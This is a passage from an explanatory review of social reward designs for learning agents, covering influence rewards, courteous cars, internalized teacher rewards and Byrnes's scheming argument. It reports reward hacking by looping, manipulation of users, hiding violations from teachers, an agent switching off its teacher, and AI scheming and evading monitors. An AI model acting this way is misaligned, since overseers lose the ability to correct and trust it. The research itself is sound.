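| Envy of those with more | Everyone's rewards | Fines them | Destroys wealth |
| Sum of payoffs | Both players' payoffs | Exploited | Keeps cooperating when that doesn't help |
| Equality | Both players' payoffs | Defects in return | Satisfied by shared failure |
| Rule against betraying cooperators | The partner's last move | Exploited, unless it learns to retaliate | Depends on what counts as defection |
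| Self-sanctions | Everyone's well-being | Not tested | May miss its own goal |

The moral rule is the easiest to use outside a simulator, as Tennant and colleagues (2025) point out. A deontological agent only has to remember a single move, while their utilitarian agent has to know or reliably estimate both players' rewards.

None of these agents protects itself from selfish partners while still cooperating reliably with everyone else, though this ability may not have to come from the reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models with Advantage Alignment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a harder negotiation game, they cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided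 exploitation by agents trained without it. But reciprocity can also be part of the reward. Hughes and colleagues describe earlier agents that were rewarded for matching how nice the other players were and that cooperated in Clean Up.

Predicting reactions would help most when the designer has chosen the wrong standard. In Defective Coordination, for example, both players need to defect, but the deontological rule forbids an agent from defecting if its partner has just made the move labelled "cooperate". An agent that predicted its partner's reaction could recognise that the partner would welcome defection. It could also notice that nobody was pleased with an equal split that left everyone with nothing, or that a group cared about something other than cleaning.

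But the agent would then depend on the quality of its predictions, and in the evolution experiment, forecasts made the social term less reliable even though they used the other players' networks directly. The agent would also depend on whose reactions it predicted. The partner who would be glad to see the rule broken in Defective Coordination might be just as glad if breaking it harmed a third person.

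## Rewards based on how others change their behaviour

An agent earns the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues by changing what other agents do, for better or worse. Unlike rewards for reputation, fairness or keeping a rule, it doesn't depend on somebody's idea of good conduct. Groups with this reward still picked far more apples than groups without it.

### How the influence reward works

After acting, the agent considers its counterfactual actions, which are the other things it could have done in the same situation. For each one, it predicts how likely another agent would have been to make each possible move. It then averages the predictions over all its possible actions, giving more weight to those it was more likely to take. The reward measures how far the other agent's behaviour departs from this average after the action the agent really took:

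influence = Σ p × ln(p / p̄)

The sum runs over the other agent's possible moves. For each move, p is its probability after the action taken, and p̄ is its average probability. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, measured here in nats. An agent with several neighbours adds up its influence on each of them.

Suppose the other agent can only cooperate or defect, and it cooperates with probability 0.9 after the chosen action and 0.6 on average. The influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. With a weight β of 2, this adds a little under half the reward for an apple.

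Now suppose the agent has only two actions and takes each half the time. For the average to be 0.6, the second action must lead to cooperation with probability 0.3, which earns a reward of 0.18 nats. The mean of the two rewards, about 0.21, is the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures how much an observer can learn about one agent's action from the other's. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average reward always equals this mutual information, so over time the reward encourages agents to make their actions depend on one another.

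The reward also discourages an agent from being too consistent. If the agent in this example took the first action 90% of the time, the other agent would cooperate 84% of the time on average. The usual action would earn 0.015 nats, and the rare one would earn 0.72. An agent that always did the same thing would earn nothing, however much others relied on it.

### Harm can pay as well as help

The formula treats cooperation and defection as mere labels. If the other agent defects with probability 0.9 after the chosen action and 0.6 on average, the reward is again 0.23 nats. When cooperation is already the more common move, discouraging it can even pay better than encouraging it:

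| Chance of cooperation after the action, if the average is 0.6 | Influence reward, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.92 |

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that the divergence has limited use for encouraging cooperation because it captures how much behaviour changes but not how it changes. Threats count as influence too. In the games that Jaques and colleagues used, agents can fine one another, and an agent that made others flee by aiming at them would be very influential by this measure. A chatbot with this reward could likewise earn more reward by manipulating its users.

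Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but they also ran a small test in which it was helpful. One agent starts in a closed box, and another can either open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box after training, while agents with the reward opened it in 88% of episodes. This confirms that the reward works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the reward makes agents kind, because the most influential action available happened to be helpful. Shutting a free agent in the box could also have earned a reward if the game had allowed it.

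### The three experiments

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward with groups of five agents in Clean Up and Harvest.

In the basic version, the influencers read the other agents' policies directly from the simulator. They act first at each step, and the others see those actions before choosing their own. Influencers can affect only agents that don't have the reward. The best results came with one influencer in Clean Up and three in Harvest.

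The second version adds communication. At each step, every agent sends a symbol that the others receive at the next step. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses symbols, while the part that chooses moves learns from the game's own points. In Clean Up, the best setting did not use the game's points to train the symbol-choosing part.

In the third version, each agent learns a model of the others, using a second set of network layers trained to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the game. The agent uses the model to work out what others would have done if it had acted differently, so it needs no access to their policies or rewards. It earns the reward only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate. Jaques and colleagues note that this may also encourage agents to stay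 close together.

| Agents | Final group reward in Clean Up | Final group reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the agents without a social reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The version with a learned model is the most realistic, and it did best in Clean Up but worst of the three in Harvest.

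The controls suggest that the reward itself improved scores. Agents did somewhat better when they could see one another's actions, or when they learned to predict those actions without being rewarded for influence, but adding the reward improved their scores further. These results come from the best settings Jaques and colleagues found, with five training runs each. The advantage remained when they looked at the five best settings and when they scored groups higher for sharing their apples equally.

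### Why influence helped

In one Clean Up run, the only influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Agents at the river couldn't see the whole orchard, but they could see the influencer, so they could tell from whether it moved if apples had appeared. The formula favours this behaviour because an agent's actions can influence others only if those actions vary, and others have a reason to respond if the variation gives them useful information.

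The other agents were also learning from their own rewards, so they had no reason to keep following signals that led them away from apples. Jaques and colleagues make this argument about messages, which a listener can ignore. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence through messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. Part of this may reflect that some groups learned better than others, but it fits with the messages being useful. Listeners were also selective, with a speaker's influence exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps.

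Agents in the basic Clean Up experiment had another reason to respond, because the best setting also rewarded them for being influenced. Fernando and colleagues deliberately reward every agent both for influencing its partner and for letting its partner influence it. They reward an increase in mutual information rather than its level, so agents earn little from a settled routine.

These explanations depend on others being able to ignore bad influence, as an agent can with a useless message but not with a fine. Jaques and colleagues also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would lose its influence over time. In a single encounter, a liar could mislead another agent and leave.

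### When coordination isn't enough

Rewarding influence can fail even when agents share the same goal. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents that can rescue one of three animals and share the reward. Rescuing animal A together earns 11, B earns 7 and C earns 5. Two agents that always go to B are perfectly coordinated, but if either tries A alone, they lose 30 instead of earning 7. Rewarding them for coordination strengthens the habit that keeps them from discovering that A earns more.

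In this game, two methods that maximize mutual information settled on the worse rescues more often than Li and colleagues' method did. Their method stores good and bad past episodes separately, then increases mutual information in the good ones and reduces it in the bad ones.

Other results are mixed. In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020), agents that maximized mutual information beat a baseline on every measure in a game about a shared resource. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment, the broader family of rewards that includes influence, and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the results in Clean Up or Harvest. However, Heemskerk used a different learning algorithm and did not tune its settings.

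In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) compared their own method with the original influence reward on two tasks where rewards are rare. In the first, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall. In the second, they had to open a door and meet in the right room. The influence reward scored 87 on the first task and succeeded 25% of the time on the second, while their method scored 147 and succeeded 68% of the time. Their method favours actions that bring teammates closer to the values they are aiming for. It also includes an exploration bonus, which may account for some of the difference.

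### Giving influence a direction

Another way to improve the reward is to specify which changes count. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combine influence with curiosity, so that agents gain by leading others to unfamiliar situations. Zhou and colleagues measure influence on another agent's return instead of on its behaviour:

value influence = other's expected return after the action − other's expected return on average

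Unlike the original reward, this can be negative. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance with each partner. The balance rises when the partner helps the Reciprocator and falls when the Reciprocator helps the partner, and harm has the opposite effects. The social term is:

social term = balance × value influence on the partner

Suppose a partner's action raises a Reciprocator's expected return by 2, which makes the balance 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 1, it earns 2 × 1 = 2, and the balance drops to 1. If the partner had instead done 2 points of harm, the balance would be −2, and the Reciprocator would earn 2 by doing 1 point of harm in return. The balance would then move to −1, so further revenge would earn less. If the partner were a Reciprocator too, its own balance after doing the harm would be +2, which would give it a reason to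 make amends.

Zhou and colleagues found that Reciprocators could teach purely selfish learners to cooperate and resist exploitation by more complex learning methods. However, Reciprocators need to see everyone's rewards. Jaques and colleagues designed their reward to avoid this requirement, but an agent can't tell whether its influence helps others without some information about what they want.

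### Courtesy in self-driving cars

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, also use counterfactuals, but their car pays a penalty for making things worse for someone else. Earlier planning methods let cars predict how people would react to them, and some cars learned to cut in because they could count on the other driver to brake. Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to the car's cost, which works like a negative reward:

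total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost under the car's plan − human's cost in the alternative)

The human driver's cost function penalises things like going too slowly, steering or braking sharply, and getting too close to other cars. To evaluate a plan, the car predicts the human's best response and scores that response with this cost function. It replans every tenth of a second, looking one second ahead.

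The formula resembles guilt aversion, but it compares the driver's outcome with what the driver could have achieved rather than with what the driver expected. People who expect rude driving therefore get the same protection as everyone else. The car also earns no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

The result depends on which alternative the designer compares the car's behaviour with. Sun and colleagues consider a world without the car, one where the car does everything it can to help, and one where it carries on as before. In one simulation, a human wants to turn right into the path of an oncoming robot car. If turning freely inconveniences the human by 3 units and waiting by 8, making the human wait adds a courtesy penalty of 5λ under the first two alternatives, because the human could have turned freely. Under the third, the penalty is 0 because the car's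 current speed already forces the human to wait. The simulated car yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third. An aggressive car judged against its current behaviour can therefore carry on without penalty.

In other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave more space when changing lanes, and a courteous car waited to turn left until the human had passed. In the strangest result, the robot car was stuck behind an obstruction and needed to use the human's lane to get past. With a high enough λ, it reversed to block a third driver behind it so that the human could pass undisturbed. The car was rewarded for courtesy only to the human, so delaying the third driver didn't lower its reward.

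Sun and colleagues also fitted driving models to 100 real lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested them on 53 others. The model with the courtesy term matched the real drivers' paths more closely. People may therefore drive courteously, though they may also leave room for their own safety in ways the model's separate safety term misses.

The car needs to know the human's costs, and λ is hard to set. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a simpler measure, the squared difference between the human's speed and the speed limit. The car can observe this directly, but the measure also penalizes the car for delays it didn't cause. Sun and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem.

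### Rewards for predicting beliefs and reactions

An agent can earn a reward for influencing others. It can instead earn one for knowing what they think or how they will respond. This second kind of reward is nearly the reverse of ELIGN, which rewards agents for being predictable.

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built agents whose networks contain an explicit set of beliefs, such as which of two landmarks is the target. Each agent also predicts what the other agents believe, and its social reward is the negative of its average prediction error. This is meant to make agents seek out situations where they can tell what others believe, both now and later. Agents need access to one another's beliefs to calculate the reward, but only during training.

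The test was a game of deception in which two "good" agents try to get close to a target while keeping an adversary away from it. The good agents get clues about the target's location, while the adversary has to work it out by watching them.

| Agents' training | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Explicit beliefs, no reward for predicting others' | 2.21 | −15.17 |
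| Good agents also get the prediction reward | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also gets the prediction reward | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the reward did better at the other's expense. With the reward, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, and the adversary headed for a landmark more decisively. The results are averages over five training runs of one simple game, so the evidence is preliminary. But the pattern makes sense, because understanding what others believe helps an agent deceive them as well as cooperate with them. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true, so an agent could do well by keeping others predictably mistaken.

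In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) rewarded a robot for predicting people's reactions. A humanoid robot called Pepper recorded 13,938 interactions over 14 days in places such as a cafeteria. It could wait, look at someone, wave or offer a handshake. One network used recent camera images and the robot's chosen action to predict whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow. A second network chose the actions. Its reward was 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong and 0 otherwise.

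The robot earns as much for correctly predicting that nobody will respond as for correctly predicting a handshake and a smile, so this is not a reward for approval. Qureshi and colleagues still expected socially appropriate behaviour to emerge, because people also tend to choose actions when they can foresee the response.

Three volunteers judged whether the robot's choices in 560 new situations matched what a person would do. The robot scored 0.968, where 1 is perfect agreement. A robot that had learned from the same recordings, but was rewarded for successful handshakes, scored 0.949. When the researchers tried the robots in public, 51% of the first robot's handshake offers succeeded, compared with 48% for the second and 17% for one that acted at random. The differences between the two trained robots are small, so the reward for prediction worked about as well as the reward for successful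 handshakes.

The reward worked only if the penalty for getting all three predictions wrong was small. When the researchers increased it, the robot mostly waited, because people's reactions are easier to predict when the robot does nothing. An influence reward would instead encourage the robot to wave and offer handshakes. The robot also had no memory of whom it had greeted, so it kept offering its hand to the same person, and people soon stopped responding.

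### Empowerment in groups

Jaques and colleagues describe influence as a social form of empowerment. An agent's empowerment is the greatest mutual information it could create between its own actions and the future it observes. Roughly, it measures how many different futures the agent can choose between. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when several agents try to maximize empowerment with no other reward. Each agent measures control over its own future and treats the others' actions as noise. Agents can be egoistic, maximizing their own empowerment, or altruistic, maximizing another agent's.

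This favours influence that helps others over influence that hinders them, without requiring the agent to know what they want. In the box test, an altruistic agent would have a reason to free the trapped agent and a reason not to shut a free agent in.

In the first simulation, two agents each controlled a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one raised its own pendulum and held the other back. When two egoistic agents were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When one agent was altruistic, the other could often raise its pendulum even when it was too weak to do so alone.

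The second simulation used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Such a flock normally ends up moving in one direction, and each agent loses most of its control over where it goes. Egoistic agents avoided this by splitting into two streams that moved in opposite directions. The streams formed without being programmed, because each agent was protecting its own ability to turn.

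Shah and colleagues then had 99 agents maximize the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained more control and moved against the flow, while the others lined up and gave up their own freedom of direction. They were rewarded only for helping the leader, so they had no reason to protect anyone else, much as the courteous car had no reason to spare the driver it blocked.

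## Learning a reward that lasts after the teacher has gone

An agent that cleans because someone praises it for cleaning will stop if the praise stops while the agent keeps learning. Cleaning still takes time but no longer brings any reward, so each attempt turns out worse than the agent's value function predicted, and the agent becomes a little less likely to clean again. A designer could preserve the behaviour by switching off learning when the teacher leaves, but then the agent couldn't adapt to anything new.

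Psychologists call this fading "extinction". *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews how people and animals come to value things that meant nothing to them at first. Rats that have repeatedly seen a signal before getting food will press a lever just to see the signal. In a 2005 experiment, they kept pressing even after researchers had put them off the food by pairing it with sickness, so they wanted the signal itself. But like other secondary rewards, the signal gradually loses its effect if food stops following it. Human values seem to last longer, since people largely keep the ethical values they acquire in childhood and adolescence.

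### An internal substitute for praise

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose a way for socially taught behaviour to last. While a caregiver is present, her feedback trains a network to predict the social reward she gives. This network is the internalized social reward model, and it supplies the reward once she has gone. The agent's total reward is:

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

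Here R_e is the extrinsic reward, R_s is the caregiver's social reward and R_i is the internal model's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so R_i replaces R_s only in her absence. The internal model resembles the reward model in RLHF, but the agent keeps it and continues to learn from it alone.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a forerunner of this idea, a method called TAMER. A TAMER agent learns to predict a trainer's praise and criticism, then takes the action with the best predicted feedback, whether or not the trainer is there. It doesn't treat silence as feedback, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. A TAMER agent maximizes only the immediate feedback it predicts, whereas an agent that maximizes U over time can work towards a reward several steps away.

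In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's main task, an agent on a grid receives 0.4 from the caregiver for reaching a goal and loses 0.045 for each move forward. If the goal is four moves ahead, the agent nets 0.22 for the trip while the caregiver is present, ignoring discounting. After she leaves, an agent without an internal model would lose 0.18 on the same trip, so it would do better to stay put. An agent with an accurate internal model would still net 0.22.

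In an experiment run with ten random seeds, the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. Agents without the internal model then unlearned the task, while agents with it kept reaching the goal.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could learn something new from the internal model. Training with the caregiver had used a grid with one obstacle. On a grid with five, the internal reward was enough for the agent to learn to reach the goal. A memorized route would be little help if an obstacle blocked it, but an agent rewarded for arriving can find another way by trial and error. This is the main advantage of internalizing a reward instead of a behaviour, although adding obstacles is a fairly mild test of it.

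In a two-player task, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping the other player and left after 2,400 episodes. Agents with the internal model kept helping. But their reward formula doesn't include the other player's welfare. They help because the model rewards helping, and they would continue even if the help became useless, as long as the model still rewarded it.

### When the agent goes round in circles

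The internal model's accuracy depends on the feedback that trained it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used a twelfth of the training data, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached the goal less often. The agent had learned to reward-hack its own estimate of what the caregiver wanted by looping through moves that the model mistakenly rewarded.

For example, suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.045 and the goal is four steps away. The model gives a reward of only 0.2 for reaching the goal and mistakenly gives 0.15 for a move that the agent can repeat every two steps. The agent returns to the start each time it reaches the goal.

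| Behaviour over 20 steps | Internal reward | Cost of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal five times | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Repeat the loop ten times | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the caregiver were present and gave a reward of 0.4 per goal and nothing for the loop, the agent's total would be 1.1 for reaching the goal and −0.9 for looping. The agent therefore does best by reaching the goal while she is present and looping after she leaves.

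In this example the mistaken 0.15 does no harm if the model gives the goal a reward above 0.3. But if the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the agent collects that reward only once. Even with the correct reward of 0.4, the trip then earns 0.22, and looping earns more unless the goal's reward is above 0.78.

Knox and Stone (2014) had already found this problem with human trainers in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and named it "positive circuits". People tend to praise more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris-playing programs couldn't clear ten lines a game. If a trainer praises most steps, an agent can earn more reward by walking in circles than by finishing the task.

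They trained new agents with different discount factors (γ), using reward models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Performance was the worst possible for 18 of the 19 models when γ was 0.99, and for all of them when γ was 1. The predicted human reward rose as performance fell. More data might not have helped, because a perfectly accurate model of a trainer who praises every step would still reward going in circles.

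One remedy for looping is to set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the agent takes the step the trainer would praise most and ignores any praise it could collect later by going in circles. However, the trainer then has to teach every step, and the agent has no goal to pursue if something blocks the usual route. Transfer to a grid with new obstacles requires the agent to value future rewards, which is also what makes looping attractive.

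The other remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal, so that finishing doesn't cut off future reward. When Knox and Stone did this on a small grid, agents performed well at every discount factor tested below 1. These agents could recalculate the value of every square many times per step. Agents that mostly updated nearby squares did worse, which suggests the remedy may work less well on larger tasks, where a full recalculation is impractical.

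### Teachers who change, err or miss things

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments don't include a teacher whose standards shift. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the third round it always took the same acceptable but slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated its first step in that round 9.8 on average if it had behaved badly before, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well. They were judging both what the dog did and whether it had improved.

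Trainers also praise less as a learner gets better. An internal model that keeps adjusting to the latest feedback may therefore undervalue what the agent has learned best. MacGlashan and colleagues produced an example with a robot trained using TAMER. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one more reward. The robot then moved forward, because this single, weaker reward had lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still.

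The COACH algorithm treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour, so any praise makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. Without feedback the agent's behaviour doesn't change, so what it has learned doesn't fade when the teacher leaves. But a COACH agent has no model of what the teacher would have praised, so it can't keep learning without the teacher, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent keeps learning among new obstacles.

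If the teacher changes her mind after leaving, the internal model can't reflect the change. If she returns, P goes back to 1 and the formula uses her actual feedback again.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) explores this idea in a small simulated world where the AI starts as the child. People in this world get thirsty, and a "child" network can either bring them water or earn reward by doing a task of its own. A "mother" network judges the actions the child proposes. Before the mother leaves, the child learns from these judgments to score each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the person affected.

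In one experiment, the mother's rule was too cautious in one place and missed a harm in another. Balogh compared three ways for the child to learn after that:

| What the child's score learns from | The over-cautious rule | The missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Keeps it | Keeps missing it |
| What happens to the person affected | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| That, plus the child's own reward | Corrects it | Exploits it in four runs out of five |

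An internal model that never changes preserves the teacher's mistakes, and one that learns from the wrong source can exploit them. Balogh calculated how much bad advice it would take for ignoring a request to count as acceptable. Ignoring a request should score 0.2, and an acceptable action needs at least 0.5. If a share f of the training weight comes from a source that approves of everything, the score settles at 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches 0.5 when f is 0.375. The designer still defines harm in advance, so an error in that definition would remain.

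Finally, the agent may deceive its teacher. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training penalizes only the violations that someone notices. If a caregiver praises a tidy room without seeing the mess under the bed, her praise trains the internal model to reward hiding the mess. The agent could then keep hiding messes after she has gone, even though there is nobody to deceive.

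### When other rewards grow

A large enough extrinsic reward can outweigh the reward from even an accurate internal model, because the formula adds the two. Balogh works through a similar case in which the child earns 3 points of thanks for bringing water and loses a fixed number of points for causing harm. With a penalty of 10, the child prefers harm once its own task earns more than 13 points, and with a penalty of 1,000 the threshold is 1,003.

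Balogh's solution is a veto. If any available actions score at least 0.5, the child must choose among them. Otherwise, it must take one with the highest score. Its own reward decides only between permitted actions, so even a large reward can't make it choose a forbidden one. The score must also account for later consequences. For example, if the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to help, doing its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it.

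The veto worked in the simulations, but its guarantee requires a correct model of the world and a fixed description of each situation in terms of 27 roles, such as whether someone needs help and how much time is left. With that description, a score learned with two people transferred to 128 people without further training. Children that had learned people's names instead of roles failed with a new person in a quarter to a third of cases.

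The veto doesn't protect the mother either. In a version where the child could switch her off while she was still teaching it, the child had reason to do so if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. When the task's reward was 6 and the reward from thanks was 3, children she trained by stopping their harmful attempts frequently switched her off in all five runs.

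### Lasting lessons in language models

Trained behaviour can fade in language models too, even without further changes to the network. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for using a coding tool. The bonus served as the teacher, although it came from a formula rather than a person. The model then worked through five rounds of mostly easy problems, where the tool's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Its prompt included a record of its choices and rewards.

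| On hard problems | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, trained model | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Tool use, original model | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| Correct answers, trained model | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| Correct answers, original model | 54.8% | 50.3% |

The original model also used the tool less, so not all of the decline came from losing what training had taught. But the trained model lost its advantage and ended up below the original on both measures. An internal reward that works only by updating the network couldn't have prevented this, because the network wasn't being updated. The agent would have to consult the reward when choosing what to do, as Balogh's child consults its score.

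Further training can also cause fading. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. One computer-using agent had avoided phishing websites before this self-training but no longer avoided them at all afterward.

Another approach builds the teacher's comments into the model's behaviour. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses written feedback in training so that the model gives better answers later, when it gets no feedback. Both of its methods beat strong baselines on tests of reasoning, mathematics and writing. This suits a model that will face similar tasks without a teacher, but it doesn't by itself give the model a reward to guide later learning.

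Leibo and colleagues propose a theory that doesn't use a stored reward. In their theory, a sanction is a message that changes what people do when they hear or remember it, even if it was aimed at someone else. An agent could therefore remember a teacher's criticism after she has gone, but that memory would have to compete with everything the agent had experienced since, including the times when ignoring her turned out well.

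## Would imagined approval restrain an agent that could not be caught?

A caregiver who praises an agent when a room looks tidy also rewards it for hiding the mess under the bed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organization Astera, thinks almost every reward function in use today encourages this kind of concealment. He argues that people often behave better because their brains also reward and punish them for what they think. He attributes this to a drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval rewarding even when it is only imagined.

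Byrnes argues that a reward that depends only on visible behaviour teaches an agent to avoid getting caught. Human social drives respond to thoughts as well as behaviour, so imagining disapproval is enough to hurt, and people come to take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. He argues that an AI trained mainly by reinforcement would have no such drive unless its designers built one in. He has no working agent to test, so his evidence comes from neuroscience, everyday experience and introspection.

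### Rewards that depend only on visible behaviour

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Points in a video game fit this definition, as does the reward model in RLHF, which scores the text a chatbot produces. Under such a reward, an undetected lie is not penalized, so a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying.

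Suppose an agent gains 1 point by breaking a rule but loses 10 if someone notices, which happens 20% of the time. It then loses 1 point on average each time it breaks the rule, so if it can't predict when someone will notice, it does best to obey. An agent that can predict this gains a point each time it breaks the rule in the other 80% of cases, so it learns to obey only when someone would notice.

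Byrnes expects small successes like these to grow into scheming, meaning pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. He compares the AI to a child who enjoys being high on a play structure and sincerely wants to go to outer space. An AI that has often gained from small undetected violations might similarly want to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power. The claim is about what the AI would do if it were sure of getting away with it, so it could be true of an AI that never gets the chance.

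One remedy is to set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the agent wants. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times has learned which attempts fail, but he still wants to escape and will do so if a riot leaves the gate open. Byrnes still recommends honeypots, but for checking an AI's motives rather than improving them.

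"Follow the rules" may not be easier to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", because learning programs cope well with exceptions. A program playing Pac-Man, for example, can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

One reader objected that AI monitors only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that Byrnes credited the misbehaving AI with perfect abilities while treating its monitors as flawed. Byrnes conceded that monitors might keep an equally capable agent from getting very far towards scheming, but he still expects the agent to learn the wrong lesson from violations they miss. Another objection was that training only rewards what happens within a limited time, so a slow plan to gain power would earn nothing. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, giving the example of his ten-year-old,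 who has a career plan for the next thirty years.

The first step is sound for an agent that can tell when it will be caught. If detection is common and the agent cannot predict it, obeying has the higher expected reward, and the argument then depends on the agent becoming capable enough to predict detection.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly inborn part that supplies goals and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that one inborn circuit responds to how other people seem to feel. Its effect depends on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about us:

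| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they like me or what I am doing, and bad if they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

These rewards can arise from thought alone. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around them has changed.

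Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. Evolution could give the brain a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If only the sight of a spider triggered a penalty, a person could end the penalty by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders are fine. The learned value function would at first assign hidden spiders a low value because they resemble visible ones, but that effect would fade, as secondary rewards do.

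He therefore suggests that the reward system itself contains a learned predictor, which reacts to the thought of a spider much as it would to the sight of one. The thought produces a real penalty, which keeps the fear from fading. For Approval Reward, seeing a friend's angry face corresponds to seeing the spider, and imagining what the friend would say corresponds to thinking about a hidden one.

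Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internalized social reward model also supplies reward when the teacher is absent, but that reward is based on what the agent does. Approval Reward would apply to a plan while the agent was still considering it. That matters for an agent that can't be caught, because the penalty would come before the agent acted.

The brain circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes acknowledges in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that it needs much more experimental evidence. Rewards for thoughts also have a practical problem, because people can avoid unpleasant thoughts. Someone who sees a friend suffering can look away, think of the friend as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. Byrnes lists these escapes and says people have an incentive to use them. He thinks they sometimes don't, partly because they like to imagine being seen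 as compassionate and partly because anxiety draws their attention back.

A reader of Byrnes's post on scheming made a similar objection about machines. If the reward depends on some internal sign of sincerity, an AI might learn to fake the sign, just as it might learn to hide a lie from a person. Byrnes partly agreed, pointing out that a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's internal state, yet his argument about scheming applies to it unchanged. So a reward that responds to thoughts is safe only if it responds to the right ones.

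### Pride when nobody is watching

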